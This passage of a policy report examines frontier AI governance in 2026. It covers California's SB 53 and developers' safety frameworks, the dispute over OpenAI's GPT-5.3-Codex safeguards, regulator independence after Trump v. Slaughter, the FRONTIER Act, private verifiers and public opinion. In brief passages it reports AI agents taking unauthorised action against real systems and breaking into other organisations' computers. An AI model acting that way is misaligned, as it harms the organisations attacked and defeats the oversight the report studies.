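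xAI's June 2026 revision is a possible problem under the California law. It weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments, and Zhu found no public explanation of any kind. That doesn't establish a breach. The law doesn't define a material change, and xAI may have published a justification that Zhu didn't find.

Legal duties can also give companies a reason to lower a voluntary standard. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It now promises to do so every twelve months, and the EU code requires an assessment only that often. Microsoft said it had changed the timing of its reviews "to align with regulatory obligations".

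Anthropic responded to the law by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. It says the framework is among the documents it uses to meet legal requirements in California and elsewhere. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher objects that the framework is much less detailed and defines levels of risk without attaching any binding safeguards to them. On this view, Anthropic kept its detailed promises in a policy the law didn't enforce, and could then drop the promise to pause without changing its legal obligations.

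Anthropic goes further than the law in one way, by promising in the compliance document to list changes to the document as well as justify them. The list covers four versions up to July 2026. The company has withdrawn the first three from its website, so outsiders can read its description of each change but can't compare the texts.

That list also suggests that the voluntary policy influences the legal one. In March 2026, six days after releasing the new Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic revised the risk levels in its compliance document. In July it changed a threshold in that document to match an edit to the voluntary policy. So far the law has given legal force to some of the company's promises but lets the company decide what most of them are.

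OpenAI was the first developer to be publicly accused of breaking its own framework under the California law. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as having a High capability in cybersecurity. Five days later, according to *They Asked for Regulation. Here's How It's Going*, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires at that level. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

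OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when a model combines High cybersecurity capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but admitted the wording of its framework was ambiguous. Gallagher points out that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that kind of independence. She adds that OpenAI acknowledged, in the safety report it published with the model, that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and found no ambiguity.

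The accusation and OpenAI's reply leave open whether the company broke the law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. OpenAI wrote the rule, tested the model and explained afterwards what the rule meant, and no independent body could decide who was right before the model's release.

If OpenAI rewrote the disputed sentence to match its own reading, it could argue that the edit was not a material change because it only clarified what the framework had always meant. The company would have to publish the new text and a justification only if the change was material.

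## Who can enforce AI safety rules, and how independent they are

California's attorney general could ask a court to settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, but by then the model would already be in use. Settling it before release would require people who can test the model, a legal right to examine it, and the power to hold it back. The table compares six bodies that have at least one of these.

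| Body | Legal basis | Who appoints and removes its head | Money | Power to inspect | Power to penalise | Formal steps by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | EU AI Act | European Commission | Commission's budget | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Commission can fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fining power began in August 2026 |
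| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department decision | Commerce Department | Part of a parent agency's yearly budget | Only if the developer agrees | None | Voluntary tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision | Science department | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Only if the developer agrees | None | Voluntary tests, some of them published |
| California attorney general | SB 53 | Voters, every four years | State budget | Receives documents, no routine inspections | Up to $1 million per violation, through a court | No lawsuit publicly known |
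| New York attorney general, with an office in the financial services department | RAISE Act | Voters choose the attorney general, the governor the department's head | State budget, plus fees from developers | Receives registrations and reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations, through a court | Law takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois attorney general | SB 315 | Voters, every four years | State budget | Relies on yearly outside audits | Civil penalties, through a court | Audits begin in 2028 |

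Apparently none of the six had penalised a developer under these rules by early December 2026. This means little for most of them, because the two institutes cannot penalise anyone, New York's law starts in January 2027, and Illinois's audits start in 2028, according to Tam's *United States* for both dates.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can fine a developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. But the AI Office is a department of the Commission and has no independence of its own. The Commission can move the office's head to another post, and the commissioners decide on fines. Commissioners serve for five years and may not take instructions from national governments, which gives the office some protection from any one country's politics. The office has much less protection from the Commission's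 other aims, such as a stronger European AI industry and good trade relations with the United States. In the competition case that Majone described, commissioners with other priorities outvoted the one responsible for competition. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) adds that European enforcement depends on coordination with national authorities and on adequate staff and money.

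The American and British institutes have the technical skill to test frontier models, but a minister or cabinet secretary could close either of them without passing a law. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) considered a text that would create a similar American centre by statute. Lewis's findings suggest that a statutory basis would help the centre survive, but this alone would not give it any power over developers.

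State attorneys general can sue, and the president can't dismiss them. But they handle everything from consumer fraud to antitrust, and they have few people who could tell whether a developer's test for dangerous biological knowledge was any good. New York may be better equipped, because its financial services department already supervises banks and can charge AI developers for supervising them.

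### Rules without power over developers

Most other countries have less binding law to enforce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 countries that host no developer of frontier AI. It recorded every provision on assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions covered at least three of these subjects. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

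Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. That can be an advantage, because an established financial or telecoms regulator has inspectors, an income and some practice at resisting ministers, which a new AI agency might need years to acquire. But these regulators mostly have power over companies that use AI. A banking supervisor can tell a bank to stop using an unsafe model, but it can't tell the developer to retest it.

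Bodies that evaluate models almost never had the power to act on what they found. Schwab and colleagues mention that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, in ten test runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. The institute published an account in July 2026 but couldn't order a developer to fix anything.

The prohibitions have a similar gap. They cover what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so officials usually have to wait until someone has misused it before they can act. That may be acceptable for fake images, where a fine can deter the next offender, but it is a poor way to deal with a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

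The survey is a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026, and it counts provisions without measuring how officials apply them. One strict law can therefore count for less in the totals than several vague strategies. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) reached a similar result in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a separate assessment of 24 countries. They found that most countries were better at setting up institutions than at verifying compliance, and that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

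### The end of removal protection in the United States

Most frontier developers are American, so the independence of an American regulator matters most. For 90 years, Congress's standard way to protect a regulator's independence was to limit the president's power to remove its commissioners. The 1914 law that created the Federal Trade Commission let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Franklin Roosevelt dismissed Commissioner William Humphrey in 1933 without claiming any of these grounds. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled the dismissal unlawful because the Commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress then gave similar protection to members of many other commissions.

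In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, on the grounds that keeping her would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court sided with him in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. In *Trump v. Cook*, it kept the protection against dismissal for governors of the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Court had already distinguished the Federal Reserve in an interim order of May 2025, which called it "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the country's first national banks. An AI regulator would have trouble qualifying for the same exception, because it would write rules, license firms and seek penalties, much as the Federal Trade Commission does.

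The Commission has already sided with the administration on state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Commission voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a policy statement. Under the statement, federal regulation would override a state law such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The president had asked for such a statement in December 2025, after dismissing both Democratic commissioners, so the vote was not a result of the ruling two days earlier.

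Congress may still be able to protect some junior officials from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court said it had allowed this for officers with limited duties and no role in making policy. That exception would not cover the head of an AI regulator but might cover an engineer who decides whether a model has passed a test. Nobody has tried to use it this way since *Slaughter*.

### Protections that remain

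Congress can give a regulator its own income, such as fees from developers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, has an unusually secure income because it draws its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress. In February 2025 its acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half. So a separate income protects a regulator from a hostile legislature only until the legislature changes the law, and it doesn't stop the regulator's own head from declining to request the money.

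Procedural requirements protect rules better than they protect enforcement, because an agency doesn't have to take comments before it drops a case. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce. Congress can still compel action by writing a specific duty with a deadline, because courts can order an agency to do what a law plainly requires, such as inspecting each underground coal mine four times a year. A judge could enforce a law that required the regulator to test every new frontier model within 60 days, but not one that merely allowed testing.

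A court acts only if someone has the right to sue. An AI law could give that right to employees, researchers or campaign groups, as environmental laws often do for citizens. They would still have to show that the violation harmed them, which is difficult when a company has skipped a test but nothing has gone wrong yet.

Permanent staff offer some continuity because most civil servants keep their jobs when the government changes. But a rule the administration completed in early 2026 makes it much easier to dismiss civil servants whose work influences policy. The administration estimates that this covers about 50,000 people. Staff can also leave, as many of the Justice Department's environmental lawyers did.

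The Government Accountability Office would also remain. The president can't dismiss its head, who serves for 15 years. The office could check every year how many models a regulator had tested and how many violations had led to a penalty. It can't impose penalties itself, so a bad report would have an effect only if members of Congress or journalists took it up.

States are the strongest remaining protection because their enforcers don't work for the president, but Washington can still put pressure on them. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. The AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on giving people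 notice. The state's attorney general remained independent of the president but had a weaker law to enforce. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its demands increase with the developer's size:

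- Every developer of such a model must publish a report on it at release and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and hire an outside auditor every year. "Large" means over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation, or IVO.

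An auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework, while an IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. With an audit, an outsider would interpret ambiguous promises like OpenAI's, though possibly months after a release. The bill would also require the government to define which changes to a framework count as material, which California's law does not do.

A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $40 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. If the chance is 5%, the expected damage is $50 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently measure such probabilities well enough to tell 1% from 5%, so the result depends heavily on who makes the estimate. The campaign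 group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) was among the organisations that asked the Senate in September to let the government set binding standards. ARI also objects that the bill lets developers weigh the costs and benefits themselves, when they have a strong incentive to release risky systems.

A new under secretary of commerce would run the system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions, yet gives the holder only 180 days to issue all the necessary rules. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote, and the bill sets no fixed term or required qualifications for the post. Developers' fees would pay for the register, but the bill's fee provision doesn't cover supervision of IVOs.

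An unenthusiastic under secretary could weaken the system without breaking the law. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licence, so if the under secretary licensed nobody, that duty would never begin. Audits would begin a year after the bill became law regardless. The House of Representatives text also allows the under secretary to raise the thresholds for coverage but not to lower them, so an administration that favoured light regulation could exempt developers, and its successor could not use the same power to cover more of them.

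Penalties can reach $1 million for each day a violation continues, much higher than in California. The US attorney general can sue for them, as can state attorneys general who have signed up to receive reports. But if the federal government sues over the same violation, the state's case stops until the federal one ends. An administration that wanted to spare a developer might therefore file its own lawsuit and settle it for a small penalty.

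The strongest power is the emergency order, which lets the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Penalties for disobeying run up to $10 million a day. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can demand a hearing and go to court. An IVO that discovers such a risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary doesn't have to act. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report require no actual harm, so the government would learn of many dangers that it couldn't yet do much about.

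Anthropic's own draft bill restrains the government more. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge to order it. Judges have life tenure, which makes them more independent than any regulator, but a judge could act only if the department asked. Both bills do more to protect developers from an overzealous secretary than to protect the public when a secretary fails to act.

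The Commerce Department's own independence therefore matters, and recent events give reason to doubt it. According to a *New York Times* report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and the sequence alone doesn't prove that Nvidia influenced the decision. But the department both promotes and polices American industry. Japan ended the same combination of duties in nuclear power, and the United States ended it in offshore drilling, after disasters in those industries.

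### The November revision

The July version of the bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office cited the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targeted. Elected state enforcers would then have relied mainly on a federal law interpreted by a federal appointee. ARI also complained that the restriction had no expiry date.

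Trahan published a new outline on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that federal law would now set a minimum and leave more protective state laws in place. Lau and colleagues, citing *Politico*, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

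The change concerning the states may be the most valuable part of the revision for lasting enforcement. If a commerce secretary stopped enforcing the federal law, a state could still enforce its own law with its own staff and in its own courts. Companies object that they would have to follow many different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. But the FRONTIER Act would affect only a few very large companies, which can comply with several sets of rules more easily than a small business can.

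LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill still in committee. It lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, can introduce it again, but Trump could veto it. Even if he signed it, his commerce secretary would choose the first under secretary. In Moe's terms, a majority in that position has good reason to write precise duties into the law and keep the states involved, because it can't rely on the person who will run the agency.

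OpenAI has endorsed mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer may support such reviews because it prefers one federal system to several state ones, or because it expects them to reassure its customers.

### Private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the inspecting to private organisations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes first steps in the same direction by several states. California will recognise qualified independent verification organisations (IVOs), but no company has to use one. Connecticut is trying out up to five IVOs, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. Illinois will require yearly audits by competent and financially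 independent auditors, but its law doesn't specify who decides which auditors qualify.

The case for private verifiers is mainly about skill and speed. They can pay higher salaries than a government department and change their tests without a new regulation. They also don't have their staff replaced when a new president takes office.

But the developer usually chooses and pays the verifier. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result, and the government must revoke the licence of an IVO that loses its independence. An IVO can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives it a good reason to report problems, as long as it believes the government will revoke its licence if it doesn't.

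Suppose, with invented numbers, that an IVO has two clients, each of which pays it 10 a year, and would need five years to replace a client. A harsh report raises the chance that a client leaves by 30 percentage points, which costs the IVO 0.3 × 50, or 15, on average. If the IVO hides a serious weakness instead, there is a 20% chance that the weakness comes to light. If the government then always revokes its licence, the IVO loses both clients, worth 100 over five years. Hiding the weakness therefore costs it 20 on average, so it writes the harsh report. If the government revokes the licence only half the time, hiding the weakness costs 10 on average, so the IVO hides it. The threat works only if the chance of revocation is above 75%, so a private verifier doesn't remove the need for a determined regulator.

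One remedy is for all developers to pay into a common fund and for someone other than the developers to assign the verifiers. In the example, the IVO would then lose no money by writing a harsh report. Kalkar and colleagues favour separating payment from evaluation, and propose that a fund administrator choose the experts who review disputed findings. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation field, which would probably gain business from such a system.

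Money, social ties and developers' control over access can all make evaluators less independent. Few people are qualified to evaluate models, and many of them share social circles and ways of thinking with developers' staff. Developers have also given evaluators limited access to models and very little time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, but disagreements soon arose over what the evaluators could publish. The offer is voluntary, so the companies could narrow it when fewer people are paying attention. A legal duty to give access would last longer. Requiring each report to go to the government and the developer at the same time, as in the FRONTIER Act, would make an unfavourable report harder to suppress.

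### Industry bodies under government supervision

Developers could also set up a joint body that writes rules and disciplines its members under a government agency's supervision. FINRA plays this role for American stockbrokers, whose fees fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties or remove its directors for misconduct.

The nuclear industry has perhaps the most encouraging example of self-regulation. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, and they still pay it to inspect and rate their plants. They expected another accident anywhere to threaten every reactor in the country, so each had a reason to care how the others behaved. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. After the government closed the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because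 operators had been sleeping on duty, the institute sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

That pressure has lasted for nearly half a century, long after the public stopped thinking about Three Mile Island. AI developers might also fear that one company's disaster would bring strict rules for all. However, American power companies mostly had local monopolies in 1979, so they could tell each other about their mistakes without helping a rival. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a safety problem at one can benefit the others. The nuclear institute also had the backing of a government regulator that could shut down a plant, while CAISI can't stop the release of a model.

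AI oversight so far is weaker than either example. In September 2026 the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord with Trump that includes internal and external audits. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. No outside agency can penalise a company that leaves.

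Government supervision also exposes a private regulator to political pressure. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, is legally private and funded by fees, but the SEC appoints its members. In July 2025 its chair left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and the SEC later approved a smaller budget for it. A joint body for AI would be similarly exposed if its supervisor worked for the president.

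### Dean Ball's case against a central regulator

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a different arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his plan, the government would license several private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless or deceitful. A private body could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke its standards, and the government could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations.

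Ball doubts that a central agency would have the expertise to keep up with AI, and he expects competing bodies to find better methods. *Slaughter* adds to the case against a central regulator, because a president who can dismiss its head at will could order it to approve a friendly company's model and delay a critic's. With several private bodies, a president would have to pressure each of them, or the agency that licenses them.

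Competition could also lower standards. If two bodies offer the same legal protection, a developer will be tempted to choose the one with the easier tests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could often choose which agency rated their mortgage securities, and many top ratings proved worthless. Ball relies on the threat of losing its licence to keep a body from becoming lax, but revoking the licence would expose all the body's clients to lawsuits at once. Officials might hesitate to do that if the clients included two of the largest developers.

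Developers would pay for the certification, and they would join only if they thought the protection was worth more than the cost. The system could keep going after the public loses interest, because companies would still fear large lawsuits. But a government could remove their motive to join by giving them the same protection without certification. Lawsuits also need an identifiable victim, so they put very little pressure on a company that skips a test for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

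## Public opinion on AI and what public pressure has produced

Large majorities in Britain and the United States tell pollsters they want stricter AI rules. How much this helps enforcement depends on how many of them act on that view and which dangers they have in mind when they do.

### What people in Britain say they want

In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how technology affects society, polled 1,928 UK adults about AI regulation. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% said it was important to regulate AI independently and 1% said it was not at all important. In the same poll, 89% wanted the government or a regulator to be able to halt the use of harmful AI tools, and 82% supported mandatory safety tests. Parker is an associate director at the institute, which argues for stricter rules.

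The 89% partly reflects the institute's question, because it is easy to call something important when no alternative is offered. The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2023) describes an earlier survey that asked who should be responsible for making sure AI is safe. An independent regulator was the most common answer, but only 41% gave it. In a 2024–25 survey reported by NatCen, the research organisation whose panel supplied the respondents, the figure was 58%.

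In 2022, before ChatGPT came out and before AI was often in the news, 62% of people in Britain already said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. When the question was repeated in a later survey of 3,513 people, the share had risen to 72%, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025).

In the late 2025 poll, 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until they have proved them safe, "even if this slows things down". Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 74% supported turning Britain's AI institute into a regulator. ControlAI campaigns for such rules, but the polling company YouGov worked with it on the survey, and the result is similar to the other results.

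Britain has nevertheless passed no law on frontier AI. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Parker notes that the government had still not proposed a bill 18 months after winning the election, and 84% of those polled worried that the government would put the technology industry's needs before the public's. The government's September 2026 AI update listed no such bill.

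One reason may be that the voters parties most want to win over care about a different issue, children's safety. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, based on a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025, found that people in the seats that decide elections hold stronger views on children's safety than the national average. A party can respond to them by extending the Online Safety Act, as the government has done, without passing any rule on how developers test their models.

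### What Americans say they want

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but many distrust the government that would have to provide it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. A 2025 Gallup poll found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

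Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reports a survey on who could be trusted to ensure proper guardrails for AI. Independent experts came first with 55%, followed by technology companies with 50%. Federal agencies came last with 42%.

This result somewhat supports the case for an independent regulator, since people prefer experts to government departments. It could equally support private verifiers. Voters might also see a new regulator as one more federal agency.

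### Has concern about losing control of AI fallen?

The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. The foundation is a non-profit that wants the public to take more interest in AI. It reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. If so, campaigners lost nearly half their potential audience while AI was becoming much more capable.

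Other polls cast doubt on a fall that large. That same summer, Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* found that 85% of 1,509 American adults were concerned about the loss of human oversight, with 58% very or extremely concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. However, human oversight is broader than control. Someone could worry about it because a hospital no longer checks an AI system's diagnoses, without ever having thought about an AI system that resists being switched off.

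General unease about AI has grown. The Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In a poll of several countries that GZERO Media (2026) described in June, many people still named AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. People may have become less worried about this particular danger and more worried about AI overall, or they may have understood the questions behind the foundation's two figures differently. Concern about control therefore seems less stable than support for regulation.

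### What people act on

In March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest and campaigning, ran a trial to test which AI harms make people willing to act. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms, then measured how willing they were to act. The lab registered its plan in advance, so it couldn't choose the most favourable analysis afterwards.

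| Harm people read about | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to human relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The highest score is exactly 100, so the scores probably compare the harms with each other. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants, over 860 people, had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence of support than a stated intention, but signing took little effort, and the participants had just spent time reading about AI for a study. The overall share also doesn't show which harm persuaded people to sign or, most important for sustaining enforcement, how many of them would still have cared six months later.

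*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by authors connected with the Seismic Foundation, also found in a study of 1,063 people that extinction was the weakest theme for getting people to act. The paper offers three reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives.

People don't always act on the harms that worry them most. In the foundation's survey, the loss of human relationships was the top concern and job losses came second, but in the British trial both motivated people much less than environmental damage did. A politician who relied on polls about worry would therefore misjudge which voters were likely to attend a meeting.

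Campaigners who talk about extinction may do some good, even though their message does little to produce action. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms.

Actual protests fit the trial's results fairly well. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a march in London in February 2026 as the largest ever protest devoted to the risks of AI. About 300 people took part, half of them with a group that focuses on harms AI already causes. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against one proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project was abandoned.

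Petitions have drawn more people than marches. In *Sign our open statement*, ControlAI claims more than 200,000 signatures for binding rules against dangerous AI models, and the support of over 100 British lawmakers. In Ohio, volunteers for a constitutional ban on large data centres had collected about 150,000 signatures by mid-November 2026. Politicians can ignore ControlAI's statement however many people sign it, but enough valid signatures in Ohio would force a vote.

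### Three waves of pressure

The table covers three periods when politicians and developers came under strong pressure over AI. It covers the campaign against data centres separately because that campaign had a different cause.

| Trigger | Response | Voluntary or binding | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023:** ChatGPT and open letters | Companies' promises to the White House | Voluntary | No federal law has replaced them |
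| | US executive order on AI | Binding | Revoked in January 2025 |
| | British and American testing institutes | Voluntary for developers | Both still testing, under new names |
| | EU duties for general-purpose AI | Binding | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| **2025:** proposed freeze on state AI laws | Senate vote to remove the freeze | Kept states' powers, but created no duty | States can still pass laws, under federal pressure |
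| | California, New York and Illinois laws | Binding | In force in California, with the main duties elsewhere still to come |
| **2026:** break-ins by AI agents | Developers' pauses | Voluntary | Developers decide when to resume |
| | White House accord | Voluntary | No agency can enforce it |
| | Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Official investigation, but no new duty | No penalty apparent |
| | Bills in Congress | Would be binding | None passed |
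| **2026:** power bills, water and noise | Local limits on data centres | Binding | Approved in November |

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. No major developer paused. A second letter, in May, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of several leading developers signed it.

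The voluntary commitments followed in July, and President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October. The order required developers of very large models to tell the government about their training and share the results of safety tests. It relied on an existing defence production law, so Biden didn't need a vote in Congress, and Donald Trump could revoke it without one on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

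The EU's duties have lasted longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Because a bill already existed, public alarm didn't have to get one started, which saved a good deal of time. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028 but has kept those for general-purpose models.

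Public pressure in 2025 was mainly defensive. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. State attorneys general, children's safety groups and 17 Republican governors objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. The vote was a clear victory for organised pressure, but it is weaker evidence of wider public opinion, since many of the most influential opponents were state officials defending their own powers.

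The victory was also incomplete, because Trump's executive order of December 2025 put pressure on the states by other means. The states remained free to legislate, however. California passed its frontier AI law in September 2025, a year after its governor had vetoed a stricter bill. New York followed in December, and Illinois in July 2026.

### The response to the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped some outside security tests and paused riskier training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a model planned for release in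 October.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Two days later Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The Speaker of the House said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and the House had only a week of work left before the elections.

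On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord described earlier. It calls for audits and a board committee at each company, and Trump described it as "morally binding". He had dismissed the danger about two weeks before.

The day after the signing, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The investigation could lead to binding orders, so it may matter more than the accord. However, Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-ins, so the public reaction to that disclosure can't have started it. The president can now fire without cause the commissioners who will decide what to do with the findings.

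### Public pressure or the companies' own alarm?

The pauses would probably have happened even if voters had never heard of them. A developer whose agents break into another company has good reason to pause, because it may face lawsuits, lose customers and discover that it can't control its own product. OpenAI also acted within weeks of its discoveries, well before anyone could vote on the subject.

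But the companies didn't act in private. The victims of a break-in could speak to the press, and staff could resign. WLRN mentions an Anthropic researcher who left and warned publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Employees who speak out are part of public pressure, even if most voters haven't heard their complaints. We could separate the two causes better if we knew how developers had responded to similar incidents that stayed secret.

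The accord is harder to classify because either of two motives could have produced a voluntary agreement. Developers wanted some coordination, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. The president had an unpopular position on AI and an election five weeks away. Both sides could expect to benefit from appearing to act.

Public pressure is much easier to see with data centres. Governor Greg Abbott had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026, after local opposition had grown, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, also report that the campaign group Public Citizen found the state still issuing some permits, and that Texas then shut down its automatic permit system. Electoral pressure produced the promise, but someone outside the government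 had to check whether officials were keeping it.

### The November elections

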